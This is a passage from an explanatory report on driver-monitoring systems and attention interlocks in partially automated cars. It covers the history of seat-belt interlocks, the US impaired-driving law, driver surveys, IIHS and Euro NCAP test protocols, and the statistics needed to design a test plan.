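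Gentler interlocks have since done better. In the Federal Register (2013), NHTSA describes a device that stopped drivers in two groups of commercial vehicles from shifting into gear for up to eight seconds unless they buckled up. Belt use rose by 20 percentage points. Drivers could wait out the delay, so they had little reason to dismantle the device. An engagement gate that requires drivers to look at the road for two seconds imposes a similarly small burden, provided it detects when they comply.

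In 2012 Congress eased its restrictions slightly, allowing NHTSA to accept belt interlocks as one way to meet its crash-protection standard, but the agency still may not require them. By then state laws, helped by police enforcement, had produced most of the increase in belt use. Observed use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992 as 42 states passed belt laws, so people's willingness to wear belts was less fixed than the revolt of 1974 had suggested.

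### The impaired-driving law and the "kill switch"

The closest current parallel is a clause in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. It required NHTSA to mandate technology in new passenger cars that detects impairment passively, without the driver blowing into a tube. The system may monitor how the driver drives, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol is over the legal limit, or do both. If it detects impairment, it must be able to "prevent or limit" the car's operation.

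The Act gave NHTSA until November 2024 to issue a rule, and carmakers two to three years after that to comply. It also allowed more time if the agency could not write a standard that met the usual legal tests, such as being practicable. The agency asked for evidence in January 2024 and missed the deadline. In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) was still urging it to act, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. A rule issued that month could not bind carmakers before December 2028.

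Some people still claim that the government will be able to switch off cars from 2027. Motor1's *Mechanic Says New 'Kill Switch' Will Allow Government Access To Your Car* covered one such claim in June 2026. A month later, *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rebutted the idea. The Act requires a device inside the car, but it does not require a remote connection or give officials any control over the vehicle.

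Even so, the opposition has some force in Congress. In November 2023, 201 House members voted to cut off funding for the rule and 229 voted against, even though nobody has yet had to use the device.

Sober drivers may also reasonably worry that the system will strand them. If Americans start their cars 500 million times a day and the system wrongly refuses one start in 100,000, it would strand 5,000 sober people every day, any of whom could take the story to the press. The Act's word "limit" allows a milder response, such as holding the car to a low speed or disabling only some functions. This would do less harm when the system misjudges a sober driver, but it would also be less effective at stopping impaired driving.

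If NHTSA writes the rule, the rule will also cover drunk people who drive by hand, whom an engagement gate cannot stop. But the agency seems in no hurry. In late November 2026 it proposed a two-year delay to another safety requirement, for better automatic braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's administrator as saying that the extra time would ensure the systems were reliable and "trusted by American drivers".

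### What drivers say in surveys

Modern surveys are more encouraging than the interviews of 1974. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) describes a national survey of just over 1,000 drivers. A majority said they would be comfortable with sensors in the steering wheel, a camera that followed their hands, or one aimed at their face, whether or not the system allowed hands-free driving. The drivers most comfortable with monitoring tended to say they would feel safer if the car checked that they were using the system properly.

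A second study, IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), surveyed about 600 regular users of partially automated driving systems, roughly 200 for each of three systems. The share who said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving was 53% for Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist, which Nissan and Infiniti sell. Sampling error alone could shift each figure by five to seven points, but the gap between the first two and the third is far larger.

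Super Cruise tracked drivers' gaze, yet its users were the most likely to treat the car as self-driving. An attention check evidently does not teach people the automation's limits. The IIHS points to advertising that showed drivers clapping along to a song with their hands off the wheel. Owners of the different systems also differed in age and sex, so neither the design nor the advertising can fully explain the difference.

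About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said they had experienced a lockout, in which the system switches off during a drive and will not come back on. Some had probably mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout. A slim majority of those who reported a lockout found it irritating, but after the researchers explained what lockouts were for, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer. Most people who had received attention reminders found them helpful, though some found them annoying.

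The largest survey, reported in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025), has answers from 3,475 Subaru owners. DriverFocus uses a camera to detect distraction and drowsiness and sounds an alert, whether or not the automation is on. Of the owners, 87% said they had it on during most or all of their drives, and 70% wanted it in their next car, although 44% found the alerts annoying. Among those who used the system, 28% had received ten or more distraction warnings in the previous 30 days.

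### Why behaviour may fall short

Subaru invited 200,000 owners to take the survey and 1.7% completed it, so the 87% may be far from the figure for all owners. Of the respondents, 69% were over 60, and older drivers tend to be less distracted and so get fewer alerts. The system also comes back on each time the car starts, unless the driver has turned it off in a personal profile, so some of the 87% may not have bothered to disable it.

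A driver who uses DriverFocus puts up with a few beeps, so a question about it does not measure how she would react to a car that withheld something she had paid for. People may also favour a device mainly for other drivers. Among the owners who used DriverFocus irregularly or never, 52% called it a good idea for all drivers, but 68% thought it a good idea for some, such as the young, the inexperienced or the old.

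Asking people what they have done, or would do to their own car, seems to work better than asking what they approve of. About a third of rental-car drivers said they would disconnect the belt device, and about a third of owners later reported a defeated interlock. Westefeld and Phillips compared drivers' reports of belt use with observers' records of the same people and found that 63% claimed to wear a belt and 60% had worn one.

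The early seat-belt buzzer appeared to double belt use in rental cars, but a study of people's own cars found no significant effect. Few people will dismantle equipment in a car they must return the next day. A carmaker that tests an attention check by lending cars for a week, or with its own employees, may get similarly misleading results. The novelty of the interlock took months to wear off, so a trial should last at least that long.

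There is little data on how often drivers switch monitoring off. Among the Subaru owners with a personal profile, 4% had turned it off in that profile, and 5% of the whole sample said they never drove with it on. Of the 133 who explained why they had turned it off, 41% complained of too many alerts and 40% said it was annoying. Cox and colleagues point out that these may be the drivers who need it most, because a distracted driver gets more alerts than an attentive one.

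Drivers of Level 2 cars often can't switch off the attention monitor without losing the automation, so the relevant measure of acceptance is how often they stop using the automation after it wrongly refuses to operate. Carmakers with connected cars could calculate this from their logs, but none appears to have published it.

### The pull to loosen the check

Carmakers receive daily complaints about attention reminders but never hear from customers whose lives the reminders saved. They also have less reason to be strict at Level 2, where the driver is legally responsible for the driving. Customers can also mistake a looser attention check for better automation, because both result in fewer interruptions.

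In a 2025 letter to Tesla, NHTSA objected to a function that seemed to recommend Full Self-Driving to drivers whom the car presumed to be drowsy (Topka, 2025). The manual told drivers to stay attentive at all times, and a drowsy person may be unable to supervise. NHTSA also cited two public statements from that August, one that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and another that the software would develop towards fewer "nags", which are its attention reminders.

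Steering for a driver who is falling asleep is defensible as an emergency measure. But a message inviting a tired driver to turn on the automation and continue the trip encourages her to rely on it when she is least able to correct it.

The letter does not seem to have changed Tesla's direction. In December 2025 an X user asked Elon Musk whether the latest version let people text while driving, and he replied that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Almost every American state bans texting while driving, and the software was still at Level 2. NHTSA has since continued investigating Tesla's crashes and traffic violations, but without a federal performance standard for driver monitoring, it has no fixed limit to enforce when a software update relaxes the check. In countries that apply Regulation 171, by contrast, a Level 2 system must issue its reminders by set times, even if customers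 dislike them.

Demand for looser checks may also be weaker than carmakers assume. In the IIHS survey of just over 1,000 drivers, more preferred steering assistance that required hands on the wheel than the hands-free kind. More than three-quarters of those who preferred hands-free would have bought either version, while fewer than half of the other drivers would have bought a hands-free one. Based on those answers, a carmaker that offered only the hands-on version would lose fewer customers than one that offered only the hands-free version.

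People who already own such systems answer differently. In a later IIHS study of users, 66% to 76% of owners, depending on the brand, preferred to let the system steer on its own, and only 13% to 18% wanted to be involved. Buyers were probably keener on the technology to begin with, and months of uneventful use may have made them more so. A maker that listens mainly to its existing customers will therefore hear stronger demand for fewer reminders than it would from the public as a whole.

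As a safeguard, makers could publish the number of reminders per 1,000 km and the share of time drivers spend looking away from the road. If an update cuts reminders and drivers look away no more than before, the software has probably become better at recognising attention, but if they look away more, the maker has loosened the check.

### Cameras pointed at faces

Since 7 July 2026, new cars in Europe have had to warn distracted drivers, which will be a large-scale test of how people feel about cabin cameras. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* reports that the warning comes after a driver looks down into the cabin for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. Reviewers were already complaining that cars mistook ordinary blinks and head movements for drowsiness.

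The EU rules require a closed loop, meaning the system should process its data in the car and not send them elsewhere. Privacy campaigners say regulators have no independent audit to confirm this. Carscoops, citing the Belgian broadcaster VRT, reports that Volvo has acknowledged that its system processes data on external servers.

Drivers in the surveys seem less worried about privacy. Only 8% of the 133 Subaru owners who explained why they had turned off monitoring mentioned it. Most of the owners had also set up a profile, which lets the same camera recognise their face and adjust the seat and mirrors. But those answers came from people who assumed that the images stayed in the car, or had never thought about it. In January 2025 America's Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of sharing drivers' location and driving data without proper consent, and some of the data had reached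 insurers. Insurers would be at least as interested in a record of how often a driver looks at her phone.

Strict privacy can deprive crash investigators of evidence they need. The single photograph that Ford's software saved in Philadelphia led them to discover that the camera could not distinguish a phone from the road behind it. A sensible compromise is to analyse the images in the car, delete them within seconds, and keep only a short log of the software's estimate of where the driver was looking, which does not need to identify the driver's face. After a crash, the car could preserve the last few seconds of video, with legal limits on who may obtain it.

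Drivers also object when the camera misreads their faces. In 2022 a Chinese motoring blogger complained that his Xpeng car had mistaken his small eyes for closed ones and lowered his driving score, and that he could do nothing to correct it. A system's average false-refusal rate can be low even if it often misjudges drivers like him.

The Subaru survey contains hints of the same problem. Only 40% of owners agreed that the system worked well with items such as sunglasses, scarves and hats, although many of the rest may have had no opinion. Among those who had set up a profile, 19% said the car recognised them only sometimes or less often. Recognising a particular face is harder than tracking a pair of eyes, so the monitoring may have failed less often than that.

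Before a buyer pays, the dealer could have each regular driver of the car take it on a short motorway drive, wearing her usual glasses, while the screen shows whether the camera is tracking her eyes. If the car can't track someone reliably, the maker should offer her hands-on steering assistance instead or refund the price of the hands-free feature. This would also give the maker a financial reason to improve its software for the faces it handles worst.

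### Making a strict check less annoying

The most direct remedy is to give fewer false alerts. Subaru suppresses distraction alerts while the turn signal is on, because a driver who is changing lanes has to look sideways. Even so, 52% of the owners who described alerts they thought were mistaken said they had been changing lanes, probably without signalling. Among 595 drivers who got alerts although they rarely or never looked away from the road, 31% had been shifting in the seat and 13% had been touching their face or head. Software that can tell a hand in front of an eye from a closed eye could wait longer before it sounds an alert. But drivers could exploit any exemption, for example by leaving the turn signal on while they read a message.

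Explaining a refusal to the driver carries less risk. The IIHS found that most people came to see lockouts as a safety feature after researchers told them the reason, and a car can explain a refusal in a few words. Many complaints about false alerts are disagreements about what counts as distraction. In the Subaru survey, 37% of the drivers who said they had been alerted while paying attention had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls. Once parked, the car could show the driver that she travelled 120 metres during the four seconds she looked at the screen. This may improve her opinion of the system more than her driving, since some of the Gothenburg drivers crashed despite being warned.

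The form of an alert also matters. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) suggests starting with a gentle vibration and adding sound only after repeated lapses or when the danger is clear. Other IIHS research indicates that drivers find vibrating lane-departure warnings less annoying. Passengers also don't notice a vibration in the driver's seat, so it doesn't embarrass the driver.

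A car could also stop repeating a warning once the driver has acknowledged it by pressing a button or putting her hands on the wheel. This is sensible for a message about the road, such as fog ahead, because repeating it adds nothing until the fog gets worse. It is dangerous for an attention reminder, because neither action proves that she is looking at the road. The car should accept only a sustained look ahead as acknowledgement of that reminder, not the brief glance that reset the Ford's timer in San Antonio.

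The remaining option is to give the driver something to do. In some cars the steering assistance switches off when she turns the wheel, even if only to move slightly away from a lorry. In others it stays on and lets her adjust the car's position within the lane, which Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) call cooperative steering in *Design intent gets lost in translation*. They surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan or Infiniti cars, showing them three videos filmed from the driver's position. In the first, the motorway was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in the third the pickup had first been weaving in and out of its lane. The table gives the share of owners who said they would have no hands on the wheel.

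| System | When the driver steers within the lane | Clear road | Pickup on the line | Weaving pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Assistance switches off | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| GM Super Cruise | Assistance pauses | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Assistance stays on | 11% | 7% | 7% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Assistance stays on | 4% | 4% | 3% |

After adjusting for how often people normally drove hands-free, owners of the cooperative systems were 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off beside the steady pickup, and 48% less likely beside the weaving one. There was no real difference on the clear road. The raw gap is only about four or five people in every hundred, because few owners in any group chose to keep their hands off. The estimates are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 9% to 61% for the steady pickup and 22% to 67% for the weaving one.

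The owners were also responding to a video rather than driving, and they had chosen their own cars. Most owners of each of the four makes believed that their system stayed on when they steered, even if it did not, so if the design affects them, it must do so through habit. Mueller suggests in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that people stop steering when they have to switch the system back on after each small correction.

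Designers who make the assistance switch off want to avoid mode confusion, in which a driver thinks the car is steering when it isn't, or the reverse. That risk seems manageable if the dashboard shows clearly who is steering and the wheel doesn't resist the driver's steering. Shared steering is the only one of these remedies that might make the driver more attentive and the car more pleasant to use, so it deserves a trial on real roads that measures how quickly drivers respond to a hazard.

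## Testing the system and getting it approved

After a carmaker settles its thresholds, alerts and lockouts, it still has to convince someone outside the company that they work. In Europe an authority must approve each type of car before sale. In the United States carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, none of which covers driver monitoring. The two consumer programmes, IIHS and Euro NCAP, publish detailed tests that an assessor can borrow from.

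### Foil, cheesecloth and a foam block

IIHS engineers evaluate a Level 2 system by imitating bad drivers and timing the car's response. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes ten sets of tests, which the engineers run in daylight and dry weather on a straight road with clear lane markings. They drive at the speed limit, or at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a track.

The testers first cover the monitoring camera with black foil and press the button that turns on the automation at least three times in 30 seconds. The automation should stay off or give an alert within 5 seconds of coming on. They then drape cheesecloth over the driver's cap, which hides her face but lets her see the road, and try again. If they cover the camera or her face while the automation is already on, the car should alert her within 10 seconds.

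Next the driver looks down at the centre of the steering wheel, once by moving only her eyes and once by moving her head. She also holds a foam block the size of a phone in both hands while watching the road, and some cars have to detect this while a weight is strapped to the wheel. The car has 15 seconds to react each time. In the longest test she looks down and holds the block for up to 35 seconds, while a colleague in the passenger seat watches the traffic.

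The remaining tests cover other ways of keeping the driver involved. Each category earns a grade, and each grade below "good" adds demerits.

| Category | What a good grade requires | Demerits if acceptable, marginal or poor |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects lapses of the eyes, head and hands | 5, 15, 30 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert, such as sound and a visual message, within 10 s; a third kind or a slowdown within 20 s | 5, 15, 30 |
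| Emergency procedures | Slowdown within 35 s, a call for help, and a lockout for the rest of the drive | 5, 15, 30 |
| Lane changes | Driver starts or confirms every one | Poor only: 5 |
| Moving off after a stop | Driver must act after 2 minutes, and must be looking ahead after a shorter stop unless the feature times out within 10 s | 1, 3, 5 |
| Shared steering | Assistance stays on while the driver moves within the lane | 3, 6, 10 |
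| Safety features | Belt fastened, and automatic braking and lane departure systems on | 10, 30, 50 |

A car is rated good overall if it has 0 to 9 demerits, acceptable with 10 to 29, marginal with 30 to 49, and poor with 50 or more. A car with a poor grade for safety features is rated poor overall, however well it monitors the driver. A car is also rated poor if it doesn't monitor the driver or never alerts her.

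In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published safeguard ratings for 14 partial driving automation systems from nine makers. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

| System and car | Monitoring | Reminders | Emergency | Lane changes, moving off and steering | Safety features | Total | Rating |
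|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate, Lexus LS | 15 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 21 | Acceptable |
| ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link, Nissan Ariya | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 45 | Marginal |
| Super Cruise, GMC Sierra | 30 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 46 | Marginal |
| ProPILOT Assist 2.0, Nissan Ariya | 30 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Poor |
| BlueCruise, Ford Mustang Mach-E | 5 | 0 | 15 | 3 | 50 | 73 | Poor |
| Autopilot, Tesla Model 3 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 | 130 | Poor |

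ProPILOT Assist 2.0 missed a marginal rating by one demerit, so the overall rating can hide how close a system came to the next one up. The category grades are more useful to a designer, and each category had at least one system that did well. Teammate gave sound and visual alerts after 4 seconds of inattention and began to slow the car after 16. The Nissan with Navi-link took about 21 seconds to add a third kind of alert, a pulse of the brakes, which was just too late for a good grade. Some cars switched their automation off without any alert when the driver unbuckled, so the driver might not have realised that she had to steer.

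In January 2026 the IIHS results page still listed only these 14 systems. It also listed a maximum operating speed of 80 mph (129 km/h) for the automation, a requirement that is not in the 2024 protocol. The grades apply to particular cars and software versions. Tesla's grades, for example, predate the December 2023 recall.

The Ford's grades point to a gap in the tests. It was graded acceptable for monitoring, the highest monitoring grade any system received, and good for its reminders. Yet in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, the camera in the same model labelled both drivers attentive. The protocol tests single long looks down, but not a driver whose eyes flick back and forth or one who holds a phone in line with the road, and it has no tests in the dark.

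The engineers also do not look for false refusals. The test driver is not allowed to wear sunglasses when the car has to track her eyes, so a car that refused to operate for anyone in sunglasses could still earn a good rating. The worst of three runs counts, but three passes are still weak evidence of reliability, because a system that misses one lapse in attention out of five would pass all three about half the time.

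### Points, a dossier and spot checks

Euro NCAP covers more kinds of inattention but takes most of its evidence from the carmaker. Driver monitoring is worth 25 of the 100 points for Safe Driving, one part of the star rating. The Euro NCAP scoring table gives only 7.5 of those points for warning the driver and the other 17.5 for changing what the car does, mostly by making its emergency systems more sensitive when the driver is distracted or impaired.

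For example, a car can earn points if its collision warning or automatic braking acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver. At 80 km/h, the top speed in the spot checks, a car travels 4.4 metres in that time. The extra sensitivity has to begin within a second of the driver looking away, well before a distraction warning is due. Lane departure systems can stay quiet while the driver is attentive, which rewards her for watching the road.

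This emphasis makes sense because an earlier automatic response still helps a driver who ignores the warning. But if a car offers both warnings and interventions, its maker may let the driver acknowledge the first distraction warning and then suppress the rest until the next trip. A driver could dismiss one beep on leaving home and then read messages for hours, protected only by the more sensitive emergency systems. In countries that apply Regulation 171, a Level 2 system would still have to give its own reminders.

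At least two months before testing, the carmaker sends in a dossier explaining how the monitor works and how well it performs. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests the values below but states that they are not pass marks. The last column, calculated separately, gives the hours of driving without a false alert needed to support each rate with 95% confidence.

| Driver's state | Share of real cases detected | False alerts per hour | Hours needed with no false alert |
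|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 60–80% | 0.05 | 60 |
| Short distraction | 60% | 0.05 | 60 |
| Phone use | 60% | 0.05 | 60 |
| Drowsiness or other impairment | 40% for drowsiness | 0.5 | 6 |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 300 |
| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 | 600 |
| Unresponsive | 60% | 0.001 | 3,000 |

The guidance suggests measuring false alerts over 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving, split equally between day and night. That is enough to establish the false-alert rate for distraction, but not the rates for microsleep, sleep or unresponsiveness.

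A car that exactly matched every suggested value would give two false alerts every three hours, most of them for drowsiness. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would get about 200. These figures partly make up for what true-positive rates leave out, but they cover alerts during a drive, not refusals when the driver presses the button.

The monitor also has to work across the required ranges of age, skin tone, eyelid opening, eyewear and light, and for drivers from small women to large men. The carmaker shows this in the dossier, but the suggested sample is only about ten people, with two for each pair of skin types and one for each range of eyelid opening. Testing one person with narrow eyes can't show how well the car monitors others who have them.

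Euro NCAP then checks some of the maker's claims on a track. It randomly picks at least half of the places where the maker says the car can detect a driver looking, such as her lap or the glovebox. The test driver wears a randomly chosen cap, hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires a long-distraction warning to come within 0.2 seconds of when it is due, and a short-distraction warning within 2 seconds. The driver closes her eyes for up to 7 seconds to imitate sleep.

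Finally, a test driver takes the car on public roads and notes every unjustified alert, such as a distraction warning while she is looking ahead. Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw a feature's points if drivers are likely to find it seriously unacceptable, which gives carmakers a reason to avoid false alerts. However, there is no published limit, and the judgement may depend on whose face the camera is tracking.

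To earn any monitoring points in Euro NCAP's star rating, a car with assisted driving must also score at least half the available points for monitoring and for shared steering in Euro NCAP's separate grading of assisted driving systems. That grading caps the credit for assistance at the score for keeping the driver engaged, so a car with 90 points for assistance and 60 for driver engagement gets only 60 for assistance. Its maker would gain no points by improving the automation without also improving the monitoring.

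### The European rule and the American gap

European law requires much less than Euro NCAP rewards. The distraction-warning rule took effect in July 2024 and has covered all new cars and goods vehicles since 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. It requires a warning when the driver looks down for 3.5 seconds, or 6 seconds below 50 km/h.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) define looking down as directing the gaze more than 30 degrees below eye level and outside the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them. The rule can therefore miss a driver looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen. It can also miss repeated short glances, because the test covers only single, uninterrupted looks. The driver can switch the warnings off, but they return the next time she starts the car. The warnings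 may also switch off automatically while an assistance system with its own suitable monitor is driving, so in a Level 2 car the slower reminders of Regulation 171 may replace them.

To approve a car, testers need only one driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. The driver looks at up to 14 places, including their lap, the gear shifter and the central screen, with the car travelling at each of two speeds. If the car misses a look, the driver repeats it up to twice, and the car fails only if it misses all three. A car that randomly misses one in five long looks would have about an 80% chance of passing all 28 checks.

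The EU rule requires carmakers to minimise false warnings but sets no limit on them, and it doesn't make the car refuse to operate. Approval is evidence that the camera works on a face that is easy to track. In March 2026, UN delegates adopted a regulation based on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The United States has no equivalent. In its report on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB described an "urgent need" for national performance requirements, which it had also asked for in 2020, and noted that IIHS and Euro NCAP already ran stricter tests. According to the reporter David Shepardson, NHTSA said it would review the latest recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise open.

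The gap in oversight extends beyond the driver-monitoring camera. The NTSB (2026) pointed out that drivers could turn off automatic braking while using BlueCruise hands-free, and could set its cruise control up to 20 mph (32 km/h) above the speed limit. A system that lets drivers turn off automatic braking would score worse in the IIHS tests, but a poor rating doesn't keep a car off the market. Regulators usually have to wait for crashes before they can force a recall.

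### A test plan for a car that checks its driver

None of these programmes tests all of an attention-gated car, so assessors need their own plan. The table gives one for a Level 2 car. The numbers of drivers are suggestions, and the next part explains some of them.

| Test | Who and where | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted lapses | Trained drivers on a closed track, at least 100 attempts for each lapse | Share that the car catches, and seconds to the first alert |
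| Attentive drivers | 150 members of the public with 20 attempts each, wearing their usual glasses, by day, by night and in low sun | False refusals for each driver and group |
| Blocked camera | Lens covered fully, half covered or smeared, before and during the drive | Refusals, alerts and whether the message gives the right cause |
| Long drives | At least 60 hours in total, in trips of two hours or more | False alerts per hour, and whether they increase with time |
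| Ordinary use | Owners or long-term borrowers for at least a month | Change in glances, hands and alerts from the first week to the last |
| Surprise hazard | The same people on a track at the end of the month | Share who avoid the object |

The scripted lapses should include those that earlier systems missed, such as repeatedly looking away for 2.5 seconds and back for half a second, or holding a phone in the line of sight to the road. Other examples are pressing the button while reading a message, hanging a weight on the wheel and putting a doll's head in front of the camera. A Level 3 car needs a different list because it should let the driver read a book without an alert, but still issue one if the driver's eyes are closed, the seat is empty or the belt is unfastened.

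The blocked-camera test needs to include a case where the driver doesn't respond. Euro NCAP requires assisted driving to switch off within 10 seconds of the monitor failing. This is reasonable if the driver is awake, but not if she has fallen asleep and her hat has slipped over her eyes. The assessor should check that the car runs its escalation sequence and stops in that case.

A month of ordinary driving reveals problems that a track test can't, because drivers learn how much inattention a system allows, as they did in the IIHS and MIT study of new Tesla drivers. That study had only 14 drivers, so an assessor should recruit several times as many. The assessor also needs a comparison group whose cars use a different alert sequence, to tell which changes the sequence caused. The assessor should then keep collecting data from the cars' logs for at least a year, since habits can take months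 to settle.

The surprise-hazard test repeats the Gothenburg experiment, in which 28% of drivers hit an object they were looking at. It measures whether the driver acts in time, which is what an attention check is meant to ensure. The test needs many drivers because each person can be surprised only once. An assessor would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 28% to 14%.

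### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a maker claims that its gate wrongly refuses fewer than one attentive driver in 1,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of n attempts in a row without a false refusal is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the car wrongly refuses attentive drivers at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability that it accepts all of 3,000 attempts is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if attentive drivers make 3,000 attempts and the car accepts them all, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, no wrongful refusals in n attempts supports a rate below roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

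At a false refusal rate of 1 in 1,000, an attentive driver who presses the button four times a day would be refused between one and two times a year.

A gate needs a false refusal rate well below the claimed limit to be likely to pass the test. If the limit is one in 1,000, a gate that refuses one attentive driver in 3,000 meets it comfortably, but has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a false refusal. The assessor can allow for this by agreeing a longer test in advance, such as no more than one false refusal in 4,750 attempts or two in 6,300. If she instead extends the test after a false refusal, it no longer gives 95% confidence in the claim.

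The formula also wrongly assumes that the attempts are independent. A camera that can't track someone's eyes on one attempt will usually fail with that person again. If the car never recognises one driver in 50 as attentive, a test in which 30 people make 100 attempts each has a 55% chance of including no such driver. The test would then miss a fault that shuts out 2% of customers. A test needs 149 randomly chosen drivers to have a 95% chance of including at least one who is affected, which is why the table uses 150 drivers.

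Even a sample of 150 drivers will include few from any small group. The assessor should therefore recruit extra drivers with narrow eyelid openings, very dark or very pale skin, strong glasses or an unusual seating position, and report their results separately. Adding them to the main sample without adjustment would make its average unrepresentative of ordinary customers.

Testing how often the car catches lapses takes fewer attempts, because the targets are lower. If the car catches 95 of 100 scripted lapses, its true rate is probably between 89% and 98%, provided the attempts are spread over several drivers.

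### What to log

The NTSB wants new Level 2 cars in the United States to record at least whether the system was available, when it engaged or refused to engage, what alerts it gave, and any faults in the monitoring, braking and steering systems. An assessor needs more detail. Each time the driver presses the button to engage the system, the log should record the time, speed and light level, whether the software classed the driver as attentive, inattentive or unknown, the reason for any refusal, and what happened in the next minute. For each alert, it should record the cause, the stage, the driver's response time, and any stop or lockout that followed.

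A log can't show whether a refusal was false, because it records only the car's assessment of the driver. During trials, the car can save a short video of every refusal and of a random sample of acceptances, with the drivers' consent. Reviewers who don't know what the car decided then judge whether each driver was attentive. Storing video would be intrusive in customers' cars, but patterns in the log can still help identify false refusals. If one driver accounts for most of the refusals, or a second attempt usually succeeds a few seconds later, the camera is a more likely cause than the driver.

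The log must also include the software version and the distance driven with the automation on and off. Without the distance, nobody can calculate a crash rate. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies report it. In 2026 the NTSB closed that request as "unacceptable action" and replaced it with the new list, which doesn't mention distance. The software version shows which cars an update has changed. After any update that affects the monitor, the assessor should repeat the scripted lapses and the attentive-driver test.

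Manufacturers may not learn that one of their cars has crashed. The NTSB found that Ford's data programmes didn't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, and it wants Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of crashes automatically.

### Whether the tests predict fewer crashes

The best available crash studies concern the automation itself. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of the IIHS, examined insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019. IIHS (2024) reports that claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking. Adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation made no further difference. BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017 with collision warning and automatic braking had 13% fewer such claims. Adding adaptive cruise control increased the reduction to 25%, but adding partial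 automation made no significant further difference.

Insurance claims data don't show the type of road or whether the automation was on, and many claims are for low-speed collisions in town. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states to study the types of crash that partial automation could prevent. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while those with only collision warning and braking had 49% fewer.

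Nissan Rogues with partial automation had lower crash rates, but the automation did not appear to be the main reason. When a researcher separated the results by road type, the reduction was just as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system. It was largest in the dark, and these Rogues were also more likely to have better headlights, which probably explains part of the difference. An assessor who compares crash rates between trim levels could wrongly credit the automation in the same way.

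These studies compare cars with and without automation, not cars with strict and lax safeguards, and the cars were built before the IIHS began rating safeguards. They can't show whether a good rating or a high Euro NCAP score leads to fewer crashes. The evidence for the monitoring tests is indirect, such as the Gothenburg drivers who looked at the road less and were more likely to crash. The evidence for keeping automatic braking on is much stronger because it comes from claims and crash records, and the IIHS gives its safety-features category the most weight. Euro NCAP's points for earlier braking build on the same evidence, though how much the extra 0.2 seconds helps is a separate question.

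A direct study of whether strict safeguards reduce crashes would have to be large. Suppose cars with lax safeguards have one injury crash per 1.5 million km with the automation on, and strict safeguards cut the rate by a fifth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need more than 500 million km in each group and about 640 crashes in total. At 5,000 automated km per car per year, that is about 100,000 cars of each kind for a year. Insurers can't run this study, because their claims data don't include whether the automation was on. Carmakers with large connected fleets could, if they logged the distance driven with the automation on and pooled their results with rivals that use different safeguards.
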